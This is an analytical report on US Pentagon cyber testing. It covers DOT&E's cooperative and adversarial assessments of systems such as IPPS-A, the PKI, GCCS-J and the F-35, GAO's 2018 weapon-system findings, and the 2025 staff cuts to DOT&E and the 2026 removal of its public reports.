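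More cyber tests followed the 2020 attack, but DOT&E reached no conclusion about the record as a whole in its chapters for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Both chapters cover a test of the billing component, and DOT&E says testers can't evaluate that component's survivability separately. The record may be much safer than it was in 2021, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

### A personnel system whose repairs held

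The Army's Integrated Personnel and Pay System (IPPS-A) stores soldiers' records and handles promotions, transfers and leave, and the Army eventually wants it to handle their pay too. Release 2, for the National Guard, had its cooperative assessment in August 2018 and its adversarial assessment in early 2019, during a trial with the Pennsylvania National Guard. DOT&E judged it survivable against an outside attacker with limited capabilities and more secure than the first release.

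The result is good, but its scope is narrow. "Limited" is the second-lowest of DOT&E's four levels of attacker, and the published verdict doesn't cover attackers who start as insiders or nearsiders. Those starting positions matter because the system gives ordinary soldiers a login. More than 1,300 soldiers used the self-service pages during the trial, and any of their passwords might have been useful to an intruder.

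Release 3 of the Integrated Personnel and Pay System extended the system to the whole Army. DOT&E said in *Integrated Personnel and Pay System*, part of its fiscal year 2022 report, that the cooperative assessment had produced no high-risk findings and that security had improved since Release 2. DOT&E later reported that the adversarial assessment took place in May 2023, after the Army had deployed the release.

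A year later, DOT&E described the data from both phases as adequate, classified the findings and reported that the program office was working on them. The record doesn't show that the attack uncovered anything serious that the cooperative assessment had missed. The classified findings come from a long user test that included both phases, and a cooperative assessment with no high-risk findings could still have produced many lesser ones.

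Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the Army then ran a test to check the repairs. The Threat Systems Management Office, an Army organisation that operates red teams, examined the cyber fixes. According to DOT&E, the Army's testers found that the program had fixed the problems found earlier. DOT&E ended its oversight of this version in July 2025 because the testing needed for formal acquisition decisions was complete.

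This is the clearest public example of successful repairs among the four systems, because testers examined the fixes themselves instead of relying on the program office's account. But checking known faults involves less than mounting a new attack, since a team can confirm that old faults are fixed without looking for others. DOT&E had planned to assess the system's survivability after the test, but in its public chapter it reported only that the repairs had worked.

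Adding payroll will also make the system a more attractive target, because an intruder might be able to redirect a soldier's salary as well as learn the soldier's address. DOT&E therefore asked the Army to keep testing until the payroll function was fully released, with all of the system's real connections to other systems in place.

### Identity certificates and the repairs nobody retested

The Pentagon's public key infrastructure (PKI) issues certificates, digital credentials that let computers verify the identity of a user or of another machine. If attackers could obtain false certificates, other systems might accept them as trusted users, so a weakness here could do damage far beyond the PKI itself. The NSA developed the current version, which has three main parts:

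- **Token Management System:** manages the smartcards that people use on the Pentagon's secret network.
- **Alternate Token System:** manages smartcards on the unclassified network for administrators and for people who can't have the standard military card.
- **Non-Person Entity system:** issues certificates to devices such as routers and web servers.

JITC carried out cooperative assessments of the device system in February 2018 and the alternate tokens in March, and an adversarial assessment of the device system in June. The results are classified, but DOT&E reported that the program office decided in July to postpone a wider operational assessment until the end of the year because of early findings from the alternate tokens' cooperative assessment and faults found during development. JITC repeated both cooperative assessments in October.

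The device system's red-team attack took place before the October retest, so its results may describe a version that the program had since changed.

*Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, from DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2021, gave more specific results from the next round. It found that the alternate token system was not secure against a moderately capable nearsider or an advanced outsider. This suggests that an attacker who starts closer needs less skill. DOT&E didn't say how the system would fare against a moderately capable outsider, so the published results don't show that it would be safe against one.

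Testers found some security problems outside the cyber phases. While checking whether the system worked for its users, they noticed delays in reaching the list of cancelled certificates, which could have let people into restricted systems with credentials that were no longer valid. They also found that the Pentagon couldn't account for more than 143,000 smartcards.

DOT&E reported that the program office had interfered with the collection of test data and with the testers' investigations. DOT&E was still able to reach its conclusions, but it wrote to the NSA's leaders to prevent further interference. The incident was awkward for the NSA because it also certifies the red teams that test other organizations' systems. DOT&E recommended that the alternate token system go through both phases again, with an advanced attacker, before full deployment in mid-2023.

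Full deployment came later. DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2023 that the program was still repairing the alternate token system before its next test, and confirmed a year later that JITC had completed a cyber assessment of it. The detailed results are classified.

In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E said it had judged the Token Management System survivable and the device system not survivable against moderately capable attackers. The program office then dealt with all but one of the device system's problems, but it held no further operational cyber test before the NSA's acquisition executive signed the deployment decision in December 2024.

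These repairs may be as good as the Army's, but the evidence for them is weaker because no operational tester tried to get past them before the decision. Such tests matter because repairs can be incomplete. When testers went back to the health record after months of organised repair work, they found more than half of the known vulnerabilities still in place. DOT&E has now asked for regular cyber assessments as the PKI moves to commercial cloud services, a move that will change much of what earlier teams examined.

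In 2016, JITC and the NSA carried out a cooperative assessment of the Token Management System. That same year, one of the long-running red teams discovered a significant PKI vulnerability during a separate assessment, and DOT&E planned a classified memorandum about it. The public account doesn't identify which part of the PKI was vulnerable, so we can't tell whether the cooperative testers had a chance to find it.

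### A command system with one curtailed attack and one postponed

The Global Command and Control System – Joint (GCCS-J) combines reports from many sensors into a map of friendly and enemy forces, and warns commanders of missile launches. A second component, the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), helps them plan the movement of troops and equipment. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) develops both.

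*Global Command and Control System*, from DOT&E's fiscal year 2015 report, judged the main component not survivable. DISA had not fixed all the vulnerabilities the NSA had found, and testers had discovered more during military exercises. JITC carried out both phases that winter at US Pacific Command headquarters in Hawaii. While there, the testers helped correct earlier vulnerabilities, and the system became more secure.

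DOT&E reported that an attacker of limited to moderate ability could still exploit it. The office also asked DISA to apply the remedies at every other location and verify them. A repair in Hawaii does not protect a headquarters in Florida that runs the same software with the old settings, so a test can improve one site while leaving most others unchanged.

JOPES was harder to test. JITC began a cooperative assessment of one version in April 2015 but had to stop because of software defects. Two years later, DOT&E still listed the survivability of the version in use as undetermined. In early 2018, testers carried out both the cooperative and adversarial assessments remotely on the main JOPES server in the Pentagon. The adversarial assessment began only 18 days after the cooperative one ended, which left little time for repairs.

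DISA's own red team completed two of its seven planned attacks on JOPES, none of them advanced, and didn't follow the test plan that DOT&E had approved. DOT&E ruled the testing inadequate and declined to say whether JOPES was survivable. It didn't publish the results of the two completed attacks, but its decision was right whatever they were, because two attacks were weak evidence about the other five. DISA agreed to do more testing with advanced attacks.

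The main component moved to a new version without results from cyber testing. In 2019 a steering council declared the new software ready for use from 1 September, although an operational assessment that spring had found it ineffective and unstable. According to DOT&E, JITC was planning the cyber tests for the first half of 2020.

In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E said that JITC had not done operational cyber testing of the version then under review, and recommended both cooperative and adversarial assessments. They were due the following year, but DISA postponed them until the first half of 2026 because the combatant command that was to host them was unavailable. A working headquarters is the most realistic place to test such a system, but also one of the hardest to schedule. Meanwhile, the Pentagon released further versions, and each site could choose when to install them.

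The earlier result can't substitute for the postponed tests, because the version that testers attacked in Hawaii used different software and ran about ten years before those tests were due. The newer version may be stronger or weaker.

### Three of nine cyber tests on the F-35

The public record on the F-35 fighter is less complete. DOT&E reported that its testers had planned nine cyber events for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and carried out three. It didn't say which of them were cooperative or adversarial, so the results can't be used to trace how one phase led to the other.

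The delays occurred mainly because the cyber test team had lost many of its people. The program office's funding priorities also limited testing opportunities. The team planned to hold the missing events in fiscal year 2026.

Even the completed tests were seriously limited, because the only aircraft available for cyber testing were permanently grounded. Engineers were also using them to develop software, so testers had to avoid anything that might disrupt that work. The program office had set aside a retired test aircraft for the cyber team, which could presumably take more risks with it, but the transfer was late.

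DOT&E wants the program to find out how a cyberattack affects the aircraft's components and then reproduce those effects in the simulator where pilots rehearse missions. For example, testers might learn on the ground that an attack can blank a display, and then see how pilots cope when that happens during a simulated air battle. DOT&E has recommended this every year since fiscal year 2022.

Testing in fiscal year 2018 found that some earlier vulnerabilities "still had not been remedied", according to a DOT&E report quoted in BloombergQuint's *The Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Is Falling Behind*. By fiscal year 2025 the program had fixed many cyber deficiencies, but that year's tests revealed more. DOT&E wants testers to verify the fixes in the aircraft's maintenance and logistics software before the program moves it to a new system. Otherwise, old weaknesses could carry over.

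### Results that are pending or missing

Some systems have undergone both assessments without a published evaluation. JITC ran a cooperative assessment of a group of battlefield medical applications in April 2025 and an adversarial assessment in June, and DOT&E said it would issue a report in fiscal year 2026. The Army ran a cooperative assessment of a new radar warning receiver in December 2023 and an adversarial assessment aboard an Apache helicopter in March 2024. It also asked aircrew during flight tests how they would recognise and respond to a cyber attack. DOT&E planned to include its evaluation of the receiver in a classified report.

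In June 2025, DOT&E judged the first release of a new system for distributing encryption keys operationally effective, with one exception. JITC had not yet carried out the cyber assessment.

US Cyber Command is assembling the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture from separate programs to plan, rehearse and carry out offensive and defensive cyber operations. It includes a platform for storing and analysing data, a command and control system, a training environment, and the infrastructure from which teams launch their operations. DOT&E said in *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, from its report for fiscal year 2025, that it had too little data to evaluate whether the architecture could keep supporting missions under cyber attack.

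The training environment went through regular operational testing, including cyber resilience tests, and the launch infrastructure went through several cyber resilience tests. But nobody carried out an operational test of the whole architecture that year or the year before.

Good results for each system wouldn't show that the systems are secure when connected. Suppose a red team attacks the training environment and the command and control system separately and can't get into either, but the command and control system accepts any file the training environment sends. An attacker who got into the training environment could use that connection to reach live operations. Testers would probably find this route only if they examined the two systems together.

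DOT&E attributed part of the problem to the pace of development. The programs update their software on different schedules, and the services' test agencies can't keep up, so the services have fielded several capabilities without enough testing. DOT&E approved a test strategy for the architecture in the summer of 2025, and Cyber Command chose JITC to lead the work. DOT&E recommended regular operational tests, starting in fiscal year 2026, and faster work on the requirements for the whole architecture.

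Without a result, it would be unwise to assume either that the architecture failed or that the military's own hackers must have well-protected tools. A commander who relies on the architecture has no public test result for judging how much of it would still work during an attack.

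## Results across programs and years

DOT&E's annual reports summarize its cyber findings for the whole department from two kinds of event. Operational tests, which include the cooperative and adversarial assessments, examine systems the Pentagon is buying. The Cyber Assessment Program sends red teams into commanders' exercises and working networks to see how well a command copes with an attack. DOT&E often discusses both in the same paragraph and rarely says whether a finding about programs came from a cooperative or an adversarial assessment.

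The other main public summary is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table lists the main findings based wholly or partly on tests of programs.

| Period | Tests behind the finding | Finding | Kind of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2013 | 33 systems | About 400 vulnerabilities | Before the two-phase procedure |
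| Fiscal year 2014 | More than 40 systems | Significant vulnerabilities in nearly every program tested | Unspecified, mostly before the procedure |
| 2012 to 2017 | Unpublished number of test reports, read by GAO | Mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all major programs tested | Unspecified mixture, partly before the procedure |
| Fiscal year 2018 | About 70 tests of 38 programs | Testers still finding mission-critical vulnerabilities | Unspecified mixture |
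| Fiscal year 2019 | More than 60 tests of 36 programs, plus nearly 40 exercise assessments | Very few quick detections followed by an effective response | Mixture of program tests and exercises |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Evaluations of 12 systems | Six survivable, two partially, four not | Unspecified, and not only cyber |

### Weaknesses in program tests, 2013 to 2019

The count for fiscal year 2013 averages about 12 vulnerabilities per system. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, developmental testers could have found roughly 90 percent of them, and Gilmore thought all of them should have been found before operational testing. So the figure partly reflects how little programs had looked for faults earlier.

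Gilmore signed the two-phase procedure only two months before fiscal year 2014 ended, so that year's results mostly describe the older kind of test. Shalal (2015), in *Nearly every U.S. arms program found vulnerable to cyber attacks*, listed misconfigured, unpatched and outdated software among the causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Cybersecurity Still Needs Much Work* added weak passwords and unnecessary network services. A cooperative assessment should find faults like these fairly easily. Gilmore again complained that earlier technical testing could have dealt with them, as C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015) also reported.

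Gilmore said that program managers had worked on problems from previous years and that security was improving, although the new tests had revealed new vulnerabilities. DOT&E also reported that about a third of the programs in operational testing that year had no problem serious enough to count against them on effectiveness, suitability or cybersecurity. This figure and the finding of significant vulnerabilities in nearly every program could both be true, because the third may include programs that had no cyber test, and a vulnerability can be significant without changing the overall verdict.

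By fiscal year 2018, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was monitoring more cyber tests than ever before. It gave the total as both "nearly 70" and "more than 70" in the same chapter, and didn't publish the share of the 38 programs that had mission-critical vulnerabilities. It reported that simple attack techniques too often put missions at risk, and that successful defenders generally had a knowledgeable operator with adequate tools. Both findings draw on exercises as well as program tests.

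The following year DOT&E sorted vulnerabilities into 11 categories and found that the three most common involved credentials, software configuration and the computers on a network. It also concluded that the Pentagon probably couldn't patch everything in time, because attackers can turn most new vulnerabilities into working attacks within 30 days. It advised the Pentagon to assume that intruders will get into every system and to concentrate repairs on the weaknesses that matter most to the mission.

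Following that advice requires good detection and recovery, and the evidence on both was poor. Testers saw very few recoveries in 2019, partly because units either had no timetable for detection and recovery or needed longer than the test lasted, and partly because there were limits on what red teams could damage. The low number therefore reflects how the tests were run more than how many units would have recovered if they'd had to.

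### The Government Accountability Office's 2018 review

GAO's auditors read test reports on selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017, including at least one program from each service. They also interviewed the military test agencies, the NSA and officials from nine program offices. They chose those offices to cover different services and kinds of weapon, so percentages based on the interviews can't be applied to the whole department.

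GAO didn't identify the systems or separate cooperative from adversarial assessments in its report. Its findings about detection and response probably come mostly from adversarial assessments and their predecessors, because defenders can respond freely in those tests.

In one test, two people gained initial access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Each of these times comes from a single test, and GAO gave no average. One Pentagon test official objected to using such times as a measure of security, because an attacker who has months to work has little reason to care whether a password takes hours or days to break. GAO kept the nine-second example only to show how easy the password was to guess.

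The testers' methods were basic too. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One system restricted what each kind of user could do, but a regular user could read an administrator's username and password because the internal communications were unencrypted. In some cases a simple scan shut down parts of a system, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after scanning.

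Once inside, test teams could often extend their access until they controlled all or part of the system. One team could see operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. These examples show that attackers could have done serious harm, but GAO didn't publish measurements of how much the intrusions impaired the units' missions.

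One team operated for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another went unnoticed even though it was being deliberately noisy, which is probably the more worrying result, because a careful enemy would have been harder to spot. Some failures of detection were human rather than technical:

- An intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers' activity, but its warning was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it.
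- Testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway.
- Several systems recorded the intrusion in their logs, but nobody read them. DOT&E had found the same habit in exercises in 2008.

If nobody noticed an attack, the testers told the operators about it so the testers could still assess the response. Even then, the response was often poor. In one test, the operators spotted the attacking team and tried to block it, but the team easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

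GAO found that one program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place because of a contractor's error. Testers of another system exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. GAO didn't calculate how often programs failed to make repairs, so 1 in 20 can't be taken as a typical rate.

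Some repairs are slow because patches can be hard to test and install. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty update could be catastrophic on an aircraft, rather than the nuisance it would be on an email system. Some weapons also have to return to particular bases to be updated.

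The tests GAO reviewed could have missed many weaknesses, since most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Most attacks were at the moderate level or below, and they generally left out industrial control systems. In one case, testers couldn't attack a contractor's corporate network even though the weapon depended on it. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of its vulnerabilities.

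Most of these systems were still under development, and programs could have fixed the faults before troops received them. Some systems did better than others, and one kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, although insiders and nearsiders could still get in. The findings are strong evidence that serious weaknesses were common in systems reaching operational testing, but they don't show how many weapons already in service had the same faults.

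GAO made no recommendations in 2018 but planned further reviews. In March 2021 it reported that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that some programs had awarded contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. That review dealt mainly with contracts, so it doesn't provide test results to compare with those in the 2018 report.

### What the Cyber Assessment Program measures

The Cyber Assessment Program grew out of the exercise assessments that Congress ordered for fiscal year 2003. It tests commands that already have their equipment, so a bad result may reflect old software, poor coordination between headquarters or a weakness in another organization's network. For example, DOT&E described a case in 2018 in which one red team's success against a command let another team attack a second command that trusted the first. A test of a single new system might miss this route.

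The program's events vary a great deal. Of the 54 it held in fiscal year 2018, 29 were cyber operations aimed at causing mission effects and only four were cooperative examinations of networks. In fiscal year 2025, according to DOT&E, it supported more than 70:

| Type of event, fiscal year 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Physical break-in assessments | 9 |
| Mission effects during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network assessments, purple teaming and tabletop exercises | 12 |
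| Assessments of offensive cyber, electronic and other non-kinetic weapons | 12 |
| Long-running red-team campaigns | 6 |
| Special capabilities and projects | 17 |

"Cooperative" has a looser meaning here than in an acquisition program's cooperative assessment. It covers open work on networks already in use, including events where defenders repair weaknesses almost as soon as the red team finds them. The assessment program also overlaps somewhat with acquisition testing. In six of the 2025 events, testers examined the Joint Fires Network, a new system that the US Indo-Pacific Command treats as a priority, and helped its developers fix problems early.

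The exercise results are somewhat more encouraging than those from program tests. In fiscal year 2014, DOT&E reported that some beginner and intermediate methods of breaking in worked less often than before, although most networks still had fundamental weaknesses. It later analysed exercises from fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams but still needed to handle incident reports faster and more accurately.

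Repairs could also be quick when senior officers cared about them. In 2018, one major command took no more than 60 days to fix every vulnerability that an assessment had identified, and the assessors verified the fixes. The commander had reported the problem to senior leaders and made it a top priority, so the result may not be typical of other commands.

In fiscal year 2025, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them during pre-deployment training. DOT&E considered this an improvement and credited a cyber defence team that worked with the ships and gave them planned responses before each assessment. DOT&E is probably right, but the result is harder to apply to ordinary operations, when crews have not just been reminded what to look for.

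That year, assessors also found deficiencies in how ships reported and classified incidents after detecting them, and in how the services shared intelligence about cyber threats. DOT&E reported that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, had measurably improved its defences, particularly in combining data from sensors on several networks, but it didn't publish the measurements.

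### Why red teams could struggle while the danger grew

In its report for fiscal year 2018, DOT&E described a growing number of cases in which red teams had trouble getting through defences or keeping access. It called this encouraging, but estimated that defences weren't improving faster than the capabilities of potential attackers. It didn't say how many of the cases came from exercises and how many from program tests.

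Defenders can improve against a red team and still be in more danger from a real enemy, because the two are different attackers. Suppose a red team takes three days to break into a network one year and five days the next, while a foreign intelligence service develops better tools and cuts its time from two days to one.

Some of the red teams' difficulty may have come from overwork rather than better defences. One Army team took part in more than 200 events in fiscal year 2018 and met its objectives in most of them, but it increasingly needed more time to do so. DOT&E attributed this partly to stronger defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare attacks like those of the enemy it was simulating.

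DOT&E's comparison with real attackers is also only an estimate. The office published no figures for how quickly either side was improving, so outsiders can't check how far ahead the attackers were.

Later reports don't settle the question. In fiscal year 2019, DOT&E said the shortage of quick detections and effective responses was consistent with earlier years, which suggests any improvement had been limited. In 2023, most commands had good outer defences but weak inner ones. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E again observed that red teams found it harder to gain and keep access, and said the teams needed more resources. The 2023 and 2025 observations come from the Cyber Assessment Program, so they aren't evidence that new systems are reaching operational tests in better condition.

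### Why the yearly figures don't show a trend

The best candidate for a long-term measure is the share of systems that DOT&E judges survivable. That share rose from 40 of 132 (30 percent) over the previous nine years to 6 of 12 (50 percent) in fiscal year 2025. The increase could be due to chance, because the 2025 figure covers only 12 systems. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of being judged survivable, independently of the others, six or more of the 12 would be judged survivable about 12 percent of the time.

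The verdicts are on survivability, which can include resistance to jamming, chemical weapons and physical weapons as well as cyber attack, though DOT&E said that cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the six less favourable verdicts in 2025. A verdict can also come in a later year than the test. DOT&E's February 2025 report on the billing component of the military's health record used tests from fiscal year 2023.

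Selection is a more serious problem than sample size. DOT&E oversees programs because they are expensive, important to combat or of interest to Congress or the department's leaders. It oversaw 173 systems at the end of fiscal year 2025, and which of them get a verdict in a given year depends largely on when their tests and reports are finished. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of office systems and 20 percent of weapons are survivable. If DOT&E evaluates ten of each, it will judge about 8 of the 20 survivable, or 40 percent. If it evaluates fifteen office systems and five weapons the next year, the figure will rise to 50 percent even if no system has become safer.

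Test officials told GAO that before about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments, arguing that they had been given no cybersecurity requirements. The early results therefore leave out many systems whose managers had paid the least attention to security. As testing spread to those systems, the results could have worsened even while the department as a whole was improving.

Counts of vulnerabilities are even harder to compare. A longer test or a better team will usually find more, so a rising count may reflect better testing. The red teams' methods have also shifted. DOT&E's study of exercises from 2014 to 2017 found that they preferred stolen credentials to software flaws, so a count of flaws may be a poor measure of how easily they got in. The rules also change from year to year. For example, commanders allowed more realistic attacks on their networks in fiscal year 2014 than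 before, which would tend to make defenders look worse.

A fair comparison would need similar systems, attacked from the same starting positions by teams of known skill with the same amount of time. DOT&E may have enough data in its testers' records to attempt this, but it classifies most of the measurements. Even for its four-year study of exercises, it published the finding that detection had improved but not the size of the improvement.

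## Who judges whether a test is adequate, and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The program office pays for both cyber assessments, and a bad result embarrasses it. The two-phase procedure therefore depends on people outside the program to decide how thorough a test must be and whether it was good enough. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut most of the staff of the office that makes those decisions, and in July 2026 it removed that office's annual reports from its public website.

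### Who pays, who tests and who decides

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires major programs to pay for their mandatory operational tests from their own funds. This gives program managers a reason to want less testing, since every extra week with a red team leaves less money for the system. The law limits the manufacturer's role more strictly. Its employees can't help conduct the test unless the military plans to have them run or maintain the system in combat, and a company that helped develop the system can't help write the criteria for evaluating it.

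The operational test agencies are independent of the program offices, but most of them belong to a service that may badly want the system. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon told the services in the 1970s to give operational testing to commands that were separate from both the developers and the eventual users and reported directly to the service's chief. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, still sees a weakness in this arrangement because military testers "ultimately answer to the service", as he told Responsible Statecraft for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

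DOT&E is not part of any military service. The president appoints its director, with the Senate's consent, and must explain any removal to Congress. The director can send observers to any operational test, see any Pentagon record he or she considers necessary, and take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval.

The director has the most power before a test begins, because a major program can't start operational testing until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans. It rejected one test plan and one master plan because there weren't enough resources to check the simulations that the evaluation would rely on.

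DOT&E relies on both its approval of the test plan and its access to data to judge whether a test was adequate. It could rule the test of the JOPES planning system inadequate because it had approved a plan with seven attacks and knew that the red team had completed only two. If the program office had set the plan, it could have called two attacks a complete test.

The law protects the director's opinions better than it protects the director's staff. It requires "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't set a number.

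### What a bad result can stop

Under the U.S. Code, a major program can't move into full production until its initial operational testing is finished and Congress's defence committees have received the director's report. The Secretary can still legally go ahead and field the system, however critical the report is.

*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says this happened with the F-35. DOT&E described its F-35 report as "informing" the decision on full production. Troops can also receive a system before a full-production decision, and the director must then report as soon as practicable. Hospitals kept adopting the military's health record system after DOT&E had judged it not survivable.

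The director can therefore block a poor test but has no power to block a system because it is poor. After the test, the office's influence depends on whether its staff find the system's faults and whether anyone with power over the program reads about them.

### The reorganisation of May 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. The office was to keep 30 civilian and 15 military posts. All other staff would receive notice within seven days, and contractor support would end in the same week. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

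Press accounts described this as a cut of either more than half or about three quarters, because they counted different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) instead counts the 94 people working there, including military staff, and going from 94 to about 45 is a cut of just over half.

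Some posts later came back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
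| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126, so they leave out some of the posts that existed before the cuts.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's action officers, who each follow particular programs, said they had more programs to cover, some of them in fields they didn't know well. Stopping one support contract, with the Institute for Defense Analyses, also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the Institute keeps the central collection of raw test data. During that time, an officer checking whether a program had fixed an old fault might have been unable to look up the earlier test.

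The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who, according to Military Times (2026), dealt with the services' acquisition officials roughly as two-star generals would. Action officers took over the deputies' roles in addition to their own jobs. A program manager who dislikes a demanding test plan may find it easier to resist these lower-ranking staff.

### Why the oversight list shrank

DOT&E approves plans and evaluates results only for programs on its oversight list, which fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. The list had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the previous four years.

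DOT&E attributes the drop to a review of which programs met its criteria. It says it merged some entries, removed others, and kept some programs only for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and vehicles perform when shot at. Military Times reported that GAO's reasons also included finished tests, cancelled programs and DOT&E's decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

Dropping an active program reduces oversight, but a merger may change only the count. Neither list of reasons includes numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 92-entry reduction each reason accounts for, or how many programs DOT&E would have kept with a full staff. The office shortened the list within about ten weeks of the cuts, which suggests that staffing mattered.

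POGO counted only programs marked for operational testing, which fell from 251 to 152, so its figures are more relevant to the two cyber phases. The XM7, the Army's new rifle, lost this oversight even though DOT&E's latest annual report had given it a low chance of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army hadn't cancelled the rifle, so at least one removal did more than clear a cancelled program from the list.

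Many programs in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for fielding systems quickly with fewer of the usual steps, were never on the list. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared the services might choose this route to avoid operational testing.

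A service can still run cooperative and adversarial assessments on a program that has left the list. But DOT&E would no longer approve the plan, so the service could shorten the attack or leave out the outside defenders without asking anyone in the Secretary's office.

### Whether the cuts affected cyber tests

No public document shows that DOT&E or a test agency dropped or shortened either phase because of the cuts. The F-35's missed cyber events and the command system's postponed assessments come closest, but DOT&E gave other reasons for both. DOT&E also had too little data to judge Cyber Command's architecture, but it had been making the same recommendations about the architecture since fiscal year 2023, two years before the cuts.

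Overall, DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests adequate in its fiscal year 2025 reports, 6 partially adequate and 4 inadequate, which it called comparable to the previous nine years. The limitations it listed included networks that cyber testers weren't allowed to touch. These figures are weak evidence about the cuts, because Hegseth signed the order almost eight months into that fiscal year, and many of the tests were even older.

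The Cyber Assessment Program's staffing is mildly reassuring. It had recovered to nine of its ten civilian posts by January 2026, a much better recovery than in air, naval or land warfare. However, the program mainly examines commands and their networks. The action officers who follow an aircraft or a ship through its two cyber phases presumably work mostly in the warfare areas, which remain far smaller. Officers singled out a gap in electronic warfare expertise to GAO, so there is no specific finding about cyber skills.

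### Speed and unrecorded faults

Hegseth defends the cuts mainly as a way to increase speed. In a video that DefenseScoop reported on, he said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster". He made the argument more fully that November, when he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying and said he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

If a new radio is held back six months for a red team to test it, troops keep using the old one, which an enemy may already know how to jam. Whether the new radio is safer depends partly on whether it lets intruders into the brigade's network, and the adversarial assessment is the best way to find that out before an enemy does.

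It is less clear that the cuts save much time. Major programs still have to complete operational testing, and DOT&E still has to approve their plans. Even after the partial recovery, the office had about 3.8 listed programs for each authorised civilian post, compared with 2.1 before the cuts. Fewer people reading more plans could slow approval. Responsible Statecraft also reports that independent assessments, which it doesn't name, have found that the testing doesn't cause undue delay or cost.

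In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its two biggest acquisition routes largely did not provide for involving testers early or testing in repeated rounds. This supports the complaint that operational testing comes too late and that its results take too long to act on. It also suggests that testing should start earlier, which would require testers who have time to take part.

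The claim of redundancy is harder to assess because the department hasn't published the review behind it. The services have their own test agencies, and much of DOT&E's work is checking what those agencies do, so the two overlap in the way an audit overlaps with bookkeeping. The savings of $300 million would be about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027, and the programs would still pay for the tests themselves.

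Action officers had the opposing worry. They told GAO that the loss of staff and expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Suppose a red team logs that it reached an aircraft's maintenance server in the last hour of a test, and the service reports that the mission was unaffected. An officer who took over this program and three others last month might not know the aircraft well enough to realise that the server loads its flight software, and so might accept the report.

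GAO described this as a risk and didn't identify a case where it had happened. That is only slightly reassuring a year after the cuts, because an unrecorded fault would usually go unnoticed until the system failed or an enemy exploited it.

Congress has resisted the cuts but has not restored the posts. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E missed the deadline and had not delivered the report as of May 2026.

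### The removal of the public reports

On 27 July 2026, DOT&E's *Annual Reports* page still listed every report from 2000 to 2025. According to POGO, DOT&E removed the links on 30 July. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card the Pentagon issues to staff and contractors, to open the reports. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal.

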